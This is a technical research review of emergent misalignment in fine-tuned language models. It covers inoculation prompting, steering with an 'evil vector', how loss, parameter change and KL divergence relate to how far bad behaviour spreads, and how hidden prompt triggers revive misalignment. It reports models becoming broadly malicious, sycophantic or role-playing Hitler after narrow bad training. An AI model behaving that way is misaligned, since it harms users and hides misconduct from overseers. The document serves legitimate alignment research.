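Steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but on the three advice datasets it also made the model learn much less of the bad behavior it was trained on, so part of the reduction there may come from weaker learning. Inoculation was less effective, but its results for code and medical advice are easier to interpret because the model learned the narrow behavior just as well as it did without a defense, while its broad misalignment fell by about half. How far bad behavior spreads therefore doesn't depend only on how well the model learns the bad task.

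Steering can also hurt performance. In a reinforcement learning test on math problems, ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With strong steering, accuracy fell to 38%, while inoculation did no harm. The evil vector probably worsened the answers that the model generated for its own training.

#### A direct test of the loss

Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an inoculation prompt in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). For a question *x*, an answer *y* and an added instruction *s*, they define

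$$A = \log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

where *p* is the starting model's probability. *A* is the number of nats by which the instruction lowers the total loss on the answer. A large *A* means that the instruction "explains away" the answer and leaves less for training to put into the weights. On this account, explaining an answer and making it less surprising are the same thing.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues tested this account in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) by measuring the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly evil answers. For example, one answer to a question about helping people become more open-minded advised gaslighting them. The researchers then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

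| Added during training | Loss on the evil answers before training (nats per token) | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 92 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | about 87 |
| Prompts asking for evil | 3.36 | 32 |
| Random vector | 3.94 | about 90 |
| Evil vector of the same length | 3.97 | 33 |

The inoculation prompts lowered the loss and protected the model, as the surprise explanation predicts. The evil vector protected it just as well but raised the loss. Pre-update loss cannot explain the difference between the last two rows, where the training answers were identical and almost equally surprising, yet one model became evil and the other mostly did not.

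The direction of the surprise can explain this. As Grant and colleagues strengthened the evil vector, the loss fell until the strength reached 0.75, then rose. Training pushes the steered model toward evil below that strength, because the training answers are more evil than the model's own, and pushes it back above that strength, because they are less evil. The vectors in the table had a strength of 2, well above 0.75. At a strength of 9, the evil score after training was only 2.8.

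This push in the opposite direction also explains why steering can improve a model that is already evil. When Grant and colleagues continued training such a model on evil answers, steering left its evil score 61 points lower than training without a defense did, while inoculation made a difference of less than 1 point. In the forum thread *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project suggested that inoculation also works by making the model behave worse than its training data. Grant and colleagues' prompts do not seem to have made the model worse than its data, since the gradient along the evil direction fell only to about zero.

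Grant and colleagues tested whether direction matters by altering the gradients. When they forced the part along the evil vector to point away from evil, the evil score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it toward evil gave a score of 97.7 even on normal data, though the model also became much less coherent. But removing that part of the gradient barely helped (89.6), and inoculation worked equally well with or without it. The evil vector is therefore only one route by which training can make a model evil, and inoculation must block others.

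The experiment does not rule out a more careful version of the surprise explanation. The inoculation prompts lowered the average loss by only 9% but the evil score by about two-thirds, so the drop in loss may have been concentrated in a few important words, though Grant and colleagues did not measure whether it was. Their neutral prompts slightly raised the loss, so the experiment did not test a prompt that makes evil answers more predictable without mentioning evil. One such test would be to reveal the first few words of each answer in the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did to preserve refusals, but no published attempt to use this against emergent misalignment has turned up. The model also learned a trait that its training data displayed openly, which is not quite the same as misalignment spreading from a narrow task.

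### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

The most serious objection to all the prompt experiments is that the misalignment may remain but appear only on prompts that resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Evans's team, retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code. The models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the same questions in a teacher's request for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect varies a good deal between models, as GPT-4o models trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

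Inoculated models have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and tested it with other instructions. Harmless ones, such as a request to be direct and honest, also brought the misalignment back, but did not cause it in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The highest misalignment rate for any instruction was 31%.

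Another experiment used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. With a particular answer format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually prevented this if the test had no instruction, but with the same instruction at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes triggered it. A different inoculation prompt produced much narrower triggers, so it is hard to predict what will trigger the behavior in such a model.

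*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar triggers for a variant of the method that uses an invented word, even though the test prompts did not contain that word. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, the prompts that most strongly revived a behavior put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording did, but this evidence is only correlational.

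These results suggest a rival to the surprise explanation. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop a trait from spreading to contexts where that prompt is absent. The model may learn to show the trait when the prompt is present. On this view, the instruction works as a cue, and its content doesn't matter.

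Some evidence supports this. Grant and colleagues found that a single fixed prompt protected a model far better than a random choice among three. The average sycophancy score after training was 5.6 with the fixed prompt, 41.1 with the random choice and 94.1 without a defense. A fixed prompt is a more reliable label, but it shouldn't be much better at explaining the answers. Riché and Warncke also found that varying the wording often weakened the protection. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers for it later.

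But a label alone is rarely enough. The neutral prompts in Grant and colleagues' main comparison were also fixed, yet they preserved 95% of the evil score. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that instructions asking for the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. The strongest lowered it from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of this protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time, when an instruction acting only as a label should have brought all the misalignment back. Inoculation therefore probably combines both effects, in proportions that vary with the model and the data.

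#### Surprise that remains under the prompt

The surprise explanation can account for some of the returning misalignment. If an instruction made the bad answers perfectly predictable, the model would learn nothing from training on them and would have no misalignment to associate with the instruction. But another model usually wrote the answers, so they remain somewhat surprising even with the instruction.

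Dubiński and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 write its own insecure code in response to the educational requests. When they trained it on this code, none of its answers to the classroom versions of the questions were misaligned, compared with 8.0% after training on code written by Claude. The result also held with a second way of generating the code and with bad security advice. Part of the reason may be that the model learned very little.

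They also varied the surprise in small steps. Five models wrote obviously wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. The researchers ranked the five answers to each question by their loss under the starting model and used the rankings to make five datasets, from least to most surprising. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on each dataset with an inoculation prompt, then tested them with that prompt in place. Misalignment in DeepSeek rose from 0.2% at an average loss of 0.53 nats to 8.7% at 1.60 nats, then fell to 7.4% for the most surprising answers. In Qwen it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the same four steps.

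This is one of the few experiments on emergent misalignment that measures pre-update loss and deliberately varies it. But without the inoculation prompt in training, the pattern disappeared. DeepSeek's misalignment rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% for all five datasets and fell slightly as the answers became more surprising, and Qwen's showed no clear trend. If surprise explained the spread, misalignment should have risen here too. It may not have risen because wrong answers are all very surprising when nobody has asked for them, so differences in style between the five authors add little. The ranking also changes the mix of authors, so the datasets differed in more than loss.

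Other runs without inoculation also gave mixed results. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code in its own style produced less misalignment than training it on Claude's code (28.7% against 57.7%). But with bad security advice, the model's own answers produced more misalignment than answers from Qwen3-32B (76.8% against 56.3%). The model wrote those answers when asked for bad examples, so they were not typical of what it would say to an ordinary user. Still, familiar style doesn't reliably reduce the spread of bad behavior when the prompt gives no reason for the behavior.

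This matters in practice because Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in on-policy reinforcement learning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes limiting the triggers by training on good examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions alongside the inoculated data.

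### Making good answers more surprising

The reverse experiment would keep a set of good answers fixed, make them more surprising, and test whether the improvement spreads further. For example, researchers could train a model on sound medical advice paired with an instruction to give harmful advice, then remove the instruction and test the model's honesty in other domains. No published experiment of this kind has turned up, but two come close.

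Wichers and colleagues trained models on good data with instructions that asked for bad behavior, to test whether inoculation does harm when the data contain nothing to inoculate against. They found no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions. They did not look for a broad improvement in conduct, so the result provides little evidence about emergent alignment.

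The other is recontextualization, a method by Azarbal and colleagues that Dubiński and colleagues describe. A model first answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, and researchers then train it on those answers under instructions that permit misbehavior. This teaches the model to resist misbehavior even when it is permitted. The good answers are presumably less expected under the permissive instructions. But the method is meant to prevent particular kinds of misbehavior, and it does not show whether more surprising good answers produce a broader improvement than less surprising ones.

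Inoculating a model against a bad trait is no substitute for such an experiment, because not learning a bad trait differs from learning a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected users' false claims, even though inoculation was meant to stop them from agreeing with such claims.

The mirror experiment would also have the same ambiguity as the educational control. Good advice given against a harmful instruction is more surprising than good advice given on request, but it also suggests a firmer character. If it spread further, either the surprise or the character could be the reason. Researchers would need a second set of runs in which the same good advice was equally surprising for a morally neutral reason, such as ignoring an instruction to answer in another language.

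## Size of parameter change

According to the argument from surprise, a weaker gradient changes the weights less (premise 3), and the effects of a smaller change spread less to other domains (premise 4). Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute the size of the change, but few studies of emergent misalignment report it. Most of the evidence comes from research on lost skills, or from experiments that limit the size of the change without measuring it.

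### Measures of distance

If θ₀ is the list of weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the list afterward, the usual measure is the L2 norm of the difference:

$$\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

The size of the parameter change is the straight-line distance between the original and fine-tuned weights, in a space with billions of dimensions. Dividing it by the norm of the original weights gives the relative change. A distance of 1 is a 1% change if the original weights have a norm of 100, and a 0.1% change if they have a norm of 1,000. Relative change is useful for comparing different models, but it adds nothing when comparing good and bad runs from the same starting model, because both distances are divided by the same norm.

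In LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is the product *BA* times a scaling factor, so its size should be measured by the norm of the scaled product. The separate norms of *B* and *A* are poor measures of its size, because multiplying *B* by 10 and dividing *A* by 10 changes both norms but leaves the model unchanged.

Path length is the sum of the lengths of all the updates. A hundred updates of length 0.01 have a path length of 1 whatever their directions, but the model ends up a distance of 1 from its start only if they all point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, it ends up about 0.1 away. Because Adam's steps tend to cancel on unsurprising data, a run on such data could have nearly the same path length as a run on surprising data but end up much closer to its start. The argument depends on the end-to-end distance rather than path length, because a model's behavior depends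 only on its final weights.

### Equal distances, different behavior

A hypothetical model has two adjustable weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. The log-odds of a bad answer are −5 + 5*u* + 5*v* for questions about car repair and −5 + 5*u* for all other questions. So *u* affects the model's answers to all questions, while *v* affects only its answers about car repair.

| Weights after training | Distance moved | Bad answers on car repair | Bad answers elsewhere |
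|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0, *v* = 0 (start) | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| *u* = 1, *v* = 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| *u* = 0, *v* = 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| *u* = −1, *v* = 0 | 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| *u* = 0.5, *v* = 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 7.6% |

Raising either *u* or *v* by 1 changes the parameters by the same amount and has the same effect on car repair, but only the change in *u* spreads beyond car repair. Lowering *u* by 1 is an equally large change in the good direction, but it improves the model by less than one percentage point because there was little left to improve.

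The last row shows what plain gradient descent would do with bad car-repair advice. Both weights affect those answers equally, so training raises both, and the model reaches 50% after a parameter change of only 0.71. The smallest parameter change that produces the narrow behavior also produces some of the broad behavior.

If *u* has twice the influence, with 10*u* in both formulas instead of 5*u*, the smallest change that reaches 50% on car repair is *u* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.2, a distance of 0.45. Bad answers elsewhere rise to 27%. The parameters change less than before, but the bad behavior spreads further. So premise 4 doesn't always hold, and whether it holds for large language models is an empirical question.

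### Surprising data and the distance moved

The best direct evidence for premise 3 comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old skills during fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B, on Python exercises. They then tested the models on mathematics, science questions and database queries.

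They trained on four versions of the answers. The first was the original solutions, and the second was the same solutions rephrased by the model itself. For the third, the model wrote up to 32 solutions to each exercise and the researchers kept correct ones. The fourth used the original solutions but excluded from the loss any token that the starting model gave a probability below 0.4, which was about a quarter of all tokens. Perplexity, their measure of surprise, is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 4.83 corresponds to roughly 1.6 nats per token, and a perplexity of 1.16 to roughly 0.15 nats.

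| Training answers | Perplexity (Llama) | Norm of change (Llama) | Other skills (Llama) | Norm of change (Gemma) | Other skills (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.83 | 17.75 | −34.7% | 5.69 | −38.2% |
| Rephrased by the model | 1.69 | 7.31 | −5.3% | 5.78 | −3.2% |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | 6.53 | +3.1% | 4.03 | −8.1% |
| Original, surprising tokens left out | not given | 0.55 | −0.2% | 0.45 | +0.4% |

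In Llama, training on more surprising answers moved the weights further and did more damage, as the argument implies. The distance varied 32-fold, which is striking because Adam, the usual training algorithm for such runs, could have evened out much of the difference in gradient size.

Gemma is the exception. Training on its rephrased answers changed the weights slightly more than training on the originals did, but lowered its performance on other skills by 3.2%, compared with 38.2% for the originals.

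#### A control for distance

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on the original, surprising answers while deliberately keeping the parameter change small, and compared the results with the run that left out the surprising tokens. Their methods included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights at every step.

| Run (Llama) | Norm of change | Other skills | Python exercises |
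|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, 5% dropout | 0.75 | −9.2% | −9.8% |
| Original answers, 30% dropout, weight decay 0.2 | 0.71 | −3.5% | −8.0% |
| Original answers, 30% dropout, weight decay 0.5 | 0.54 | −11.2% | +2.9% |
| Surprising tokens left out | 0.55 | +1.9% | +3.1% |

When the parameters moved similar distances, training on the surprising data still did more damage, so distance cannot be the whole cause. Among the runs on the original answers, the one whose parameters moved least did the most harm. But distance still seems to matter a good deal. When it fell from 17.75 to below 1, the loss of other skills fell from 34.7% to between 3.5% and 11.2%.

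These figures are rough. The run without surprising tokens scored −0.2% on other skills in the main comparison and +1.9% here, so a loss of 3.5% is not far outside the noise. The first run in the table had no weight decay and very little dropout, which is hardly enough to shrink a change from 17.75 to 0.75, so other settings, such as the learning rate, probably differed too. A fourth run used a KL penalty and lost almost nothing, but its reported norm was 0, so it is little help in judging the effect of surprising data when parameter changes are equal in size.

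In Gemma, leaving out a random quarter of the tokens cut the loss of other skills from 38.2% to 8.6%, and leaving out the *least* surprising quarter cut it to 7.9%. Most of the benefit of leaving out surprising tokens therefore came from leaving out tokens of any kind, for reasons that are unclear. But dropping only the tokens with a probability below 0.001, about 6% of the total, cut the loss of other skills to 2.9%. Sun and colleagues found their threshold for the leak of a new fact at about the same probability.

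This evidence all concerns skills. Forgetting how to write database queries is different from becoming malicious, and the same parameter change could affect skills and conduct very differently.

### What any fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to change a model's traits somewhat. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes training three models on datasets that resembled the study's others but were meant to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did, and far less than training on the trait itself. Across 24 traits and the three models, the shifts from neutral data correlated moderately (0.46) with the average shifts from data on other traits.

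The paper suggests that arbitrary fine-tuning may undo some of the character that post-training gave the model. If so, good and bad training would look unequal even if the content of their data had equally strong effects. Suppose any fine-tuning lowers a model's conduct score by 3 points, and the content of the data raises or lowers it by 5. Bad training then lowers the score by 8 points, and good training raises it by 2. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning in general, studies of emergent misalignment would need a neutral run of similar size. A run on good data can't serve as that baseline if good data is one side of the comparison.

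Distance is also a poor predictor of how much a model forgets across different training methods. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under many settings and looked for a quantity that tracked the loss of old skills. The change in the model's outputs tracked it much better than the size, sparsity or rank of the weight change, none of which did so consistently. The abstract of *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* describes a "drift paradox", in which models that have moved about equally far can differ widely in how well they keep their general abilities.

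### When the broad solution is the cheaper one

Distance might matter in a different way, by making some solutions easier to reach than others. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) makes a case of this kind. According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), the paper found that broad misalignment is more stable and has lower loss, meaning that a model can fit narrow bad data better by becoming bad in general than by becoming bad in one domain only.

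The two-weight model shows how this could happen. When *u* has twice the influence, changing *u* alone brings bad car-repair advice to 50% at a distance of 0.5, while changing *v* alone requires a distance of 1. At any given distance, changing *u*, the broad weight, fits the narrow data better. In a real model, the counterpart of *u* might be a representation of malicious characters, acquired in pretraining, that a small parameter change can activate. This fits Evans's remark that an assistant malicious only about Python code would be a strange character.

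Drake and Eberstadt tested a related idea in Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a "persona direction" the same way as the evil vector used in preventative steering, then added it to the activations in varying amounts to see how the loss on training answers changed. On insecure code, the loss fell in the direction of the persona with a slope of −0.52, against about zero for a random direction. But on secure code the slope was −0.37, about 70% as steep. On insecure code, steering toward the persona lowered the loss little if at all, while steering away from it clearly raised the loss. Most of the slope is therefore not due to the code being insecure.

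A second set of measurements looks more specific. After full fine-tuning on four bad datasets, the size of the slope put them in the same order as the misalignment rate did:

| Bad training data | Size of loss slope along the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

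How openly harmful the answers looked did not predict the order, since of the three advice datasets, sports was rated the most harmful and medical the least. The match could still easily be luck, because there were only four datasets and one training run for each model, and Drake and Eberstadt call it tentative.

#### What this implies for good data

This reasoning also applies to good data. If a model has an equally accessible direction for scrupulous conduct, then becoming more scrupulous in general might also be the smallest parameter change that fits narrow good data. But fitting good data can reduce the loss far less. In the original two-weight model, the starting loss on a bad answer is 5.0 nats, and raising *u* by 1 lowers it to 0.69. The starting loss on a good answer is only 0.007 nats, so lowering *u* by 1 can reduce it by at most that much, and training pushes the model only very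 weakly toward the broad good solution, even though that solution is available.

The surprise of the data may determine how much training changes the model, and the efficiency of broad solutions may determine how much of that change affects its general behavior. On this view, the effects of good data could spread as readily as those of bad data if the model started out with room to improve.

To test this, researchers would need a model with plenty of room to improve, such as the helpful-only Mistral model. They would fine-tune one copy to improve only in the training domain and another to improve broadly. They would then compare the copies' losses at the same distance from the original weights, and how well each copy withstands small changes to its weights. No published version of this test on good data has turned up, though one may exist under another name. If the broad solution had lower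 loss and withstood changes better for bad data but not for good, surprise could not explain that asymmetry.

### Learning more and spreading more

Limiting the size of an update often limits how much the model learns, so a trait that spreads less may have been learned less. To separate weaker spread from weaker learning, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared behavior inside and outside the training domain across many runs. They fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the number of passes over it, the LoRA rank and the weight decay, and used a judge model to count how often each fine-tuned model showed the trait in each domain.

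They then applied a probit transform to the rates. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The transform stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where raw rates are compressed. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}}),$$

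where Φ⁻¹ is the probit and *p* is the rate of the trait. If *a* were −0.5 and *b* were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe advice 50% of the time in the training domain would do so 31% of the time outside it. At 84% inside, the rate outside would be 50%.

The line explained at least 90% of the variation for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison. The same line also fit different models fairly well. When the researchers predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. There were outliers, such as OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

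Settings that restrict the update hardly changed the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA at various ranks differed from those for full fine-tuning by at most 0.13, and changing the weight decay shifted the slope by no more than that. These settings mostly moved a model along the same line. Models trained with more restrictive settings gave less unsafe advice outside the domain because they also gave less inside it.

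For a given level of unsafe behavior in the training domain, spread depended more on which layers were trained than on limits to the size of the change. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. With training on medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all of them. Once a model had learned the unsafe advice well, a lower slope meant less spread for the same amount of learning.

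The line for sycophancy was steeper and close to equality, so a model that flattered users on legal questions did so about as often on other subjects. Which layers the researchers trained made almost no difference. Perhaps the model has a single habit of agreeing with users, rather than one for each subject. Two traits can spread to very different degrees after similar training, and that difference has no obvious connection with how far the parameters moved.

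Mukherjee and colleagues' main results don't include weight distances, so they are only indirect evidence about the size of the parameter change. Weight decay also limits distance imperfectly. In LoRA it pulls the added matrices toward zero, and so the model toward its starting point, but in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights themselves toward zero. Both traits are bad, so it is unknown whether good conduct follows a line with a similar slope.

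*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a similar pattern for general abilities. Under fixed training conditions, different runs follow the same curve relating success on the narrow task to loss of ability elsewhere. Many methods for stabilizing training change only how quickly a run moves along that curve. A method can move a run off the curve only by changing the directions in which the weights move.

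#### Where rank does matter

Drake and Eberstadt's results with insecure code do not fit this pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment fell steadily as the LoRA rank rose, giving the model more freedom to change, from 10.4% of answers at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The model's tendency to write insecure code rose over the same range, though unevenly. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, produced misalignment in only 0.3% of answers.

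Size cannot explain this. Full fine-tuning shifted the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, but it shifted them slightly away from the persona direction, while LoRA shifted them toward it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the persona the model already has.

The conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' results may come from the training data. They trained models on openly bad advice, whereas the harm in insecure code is hidden. Model size could matter too, since Drake and Eberstadt saw low misalignment at every rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The rank comparison uses only one run per rank, but the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning held across four runs.

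### Stopping early

Another way to keep the change small is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few updates during training on insecure code. They then looked for the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than a counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs that eventually became misaligned, that copy had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by update 8 of 40 and became misaligned only afterward.

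Researchers fine-tuning GPT-4o could not save intermediate copies of the model, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. If OpenAI's service uses Adam or a similar optimizer, the model's parameters probably changed by only a small fraction of the usual amount, which was evidently enough to learn the task.

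Both results suggest that a smaller change does less harm, at least with insecure code. But Schreiber and Goldstein do not report how much the weights changed, and a model that is "not significantly less aligned" could still be slightly less aligned.

Misalignment that appears late in training may have been learned earlier. In the two-weight model, suppose *u* and *v* keep rising together. When both reach 0.8, 95% of answers on car repair and 27% of answers elsewhere are bad. When both reach 1, the figures are 99% and 50%. The task looks finished while the broad behavior is still growing quickly, even though the weights have moved in the same direction throughout. Nadaf's measurements of insecure-code training also support this. The model's preference for misaligned answers rose mostly in the first 20 updates, but it seldom wrote such answers.

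Early stopping worked much less well for bad medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the progress on the task. No run could avoid the misalignment and keep 90% of its performance on the task. Part of the reason is that their test included questions about harm and safety, which overlap with reckless medical advice. Untruthfulness, which is further from the training task, again appeared late. So how much a model can change before its conduct suffers depends heavily on what it is learning.

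### Small changes that spread anyway

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that small changes are safe. They define spillover as the average squared change in a model's outputs on another set of inputs. For a model whose outputs depend linearly on its weights, the argument has two steps.

To correct an initial error of total size *r* on the training examples, the weights must move at least *r*/σ, where σ is the greatest effect that a unit of movement can have on those examples. Now let γ be the least effect that a unit of movement has on the other inputs, counting only the directions that training can use. Then the spillover must be at least proportional to

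$$\left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

Awasthi and colleagues call γ the tangent-space overlap, and they prove a similar bound for nonlinear models that stay close to their starting weights. The error *r* corresponds to surprise, so more surprise raises the minimum spillover, consistent with the argument from surprise. But γ matters just as much. Two datasets with equal errors can have very different bounds, and when γ is large, even the smallest possible parameter change has effects elsewhere.

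They tested this on two very small models, a linear regression and a single attention layer with a small network on top. They trained each on a mixture of two populations of inputs, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, fine-tuned on those, and measured the change on the other population. Spillover closely tracked the overlap between the populations. Penalizing distance from the starting weights greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large.

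We would expect this from the two-weight model. A penalty on distance favors the smallest parameter change that produces the narrow behavior, and that change involves moving the broad weight. The penalty can stop the model from learning the task, but it does not favor learning it narrowly.

Awasthi and colleagues also dispute that spillover depends on how close the other inputs are to the training inputs, because in one experiment the model's outputs changed more on more distant inputs. This experiment is weak evidence against Li and colleagues' distance account of emergent misalignment. The more distant inputs were also larger numbers, which magnify any change in a linear model, whereas Li and colleagues compared the angles between activations, which size does not affect.

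The theory describes a setting very different from fine-tuning a chat model. It assumes squared error and very few training examples. Its bound also weakens as the dataset grows, and the datasets in this field contain thousands of answers. Awasthi and colleagues say that large language models need a more detailed study.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about safety training. They argue that a model's alignment depends on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply. According to their analysis, harmless fine-tuning, such as training a mathematics tutor, can still affect safety even if it starts by moving the weights at right angles to those directions, because gradient descent bends the update toward them.

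Drake and Eberstadt added a distance penalty to full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%, and misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. This rules out the idea that full fine-tuning avoided misalignment only because its changes were so large. It can't show whether a smaller change reduces misalignment, since there was almost none to begin with. A better test of that would apply the penalty to full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which does cause broad misalignment.

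### Good and bad updates of the same size

The argument from surprise requires a comparison between good and bad data, but there is little evidence on how the size of the parameter change differs between them. Drake and Eberstadt come closest. They measured how strongly LoRA weight changes pointed along the persona direction, relative to random changes of the same size. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, the result was 3.7 times chance after training on insecure code and 1.7 times chance after training on secure answers to the same requests. The bad update therefore pointed more toward misalignment even after controlling for size. However, they had derived the persona direction from models trained on insecure code, which probably favored this result.

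They also split the weight changes from full fine-tuning on bad and good medical advice into components. When they kept only the largest components of the bad-advice change, misalignment rose steadily with the number kept, up to about 22%. With the good-advice change, it stayed near 1% however many they kept. So within the bad update, a larger change caused more spread, but the good update did no comparable harm at any size they tried. The test counted only misaligned answers, so it could not show whether the good update had improved the model.

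Premise 3 therefore looks sound as a tendency, since more surprising data usually moves the weights further, although Gemma is an exception. Premise 4 holds best when the data and the training method stay the same, because a larger change is then mostly more of the same change. It is least reliable for comparing data that pushes the model in different directions, which is the comparison the argument depends on. Even if good and bad runs ended up equally far from the starting weights, their effects could still differ greatly because of the direction of the change, the layers it affected and the room the model had to improve.

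## KL divergence: how much the outputs change

The size of a parameter change is an unreliable guide to behavior, so it makes sense to measure the change in a model's outputs directly. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model. Computing it requires only the probabilities that both models give to the same answers.

### One change, two figures

The formula is the same as for excess loss, but it now compares two models. If *P* and *Q* are their probabilities for the possible answers to a prompt, the KL divergence from *P* to *Q* is

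$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose a starting model gives sound advice about a drug 99% of the time and dangerous advice 1% of the time. After training on bad advice, it gives each half the time. With the starting model as *P*, the divergence is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64\ \text{nats}.$$

With the fine-tuned model as *P*, it is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61\ \text{nats}.$$

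Below, "forward KL" uses the starting model as *P*, and "reverse KL" uses the fine-tuned model as *P*. Forward KL is large when the model has stopped doing something it used to do often, while reverse KL is large when it now often does something it used to do rarely.

A model that improved from 50% sound advice to 99% would have the same two KL figures, swapped. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is good. Headroom matters here too, because a model that already gives 99% sound advice has little dangerous advice to give up. If it stopped giving dangerous advice altogether, its reverse KL would be only 0.01 nats.

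The divergence for whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers written by model *P*. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats for an answer of 200 tokens. Published figures can therefore differ greatly just because some are per token and others per answer.

### Which prompts?

A KL figure also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely, and compares the model before and after this training, token by token. The divergence was high throughout the answer on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. The large change on safety prompts was an intended improvement.

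For emergent misalignment, KL on the training domain shows roughly how much the model learned from the data. KL on unrelated prompts already includes the spread we want to explain, so using it as the explanation would be close to circular. For example, if the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rises from 0.1% to 20%, that change alone makes the reverse KL on those questions at least 0.88 nats.

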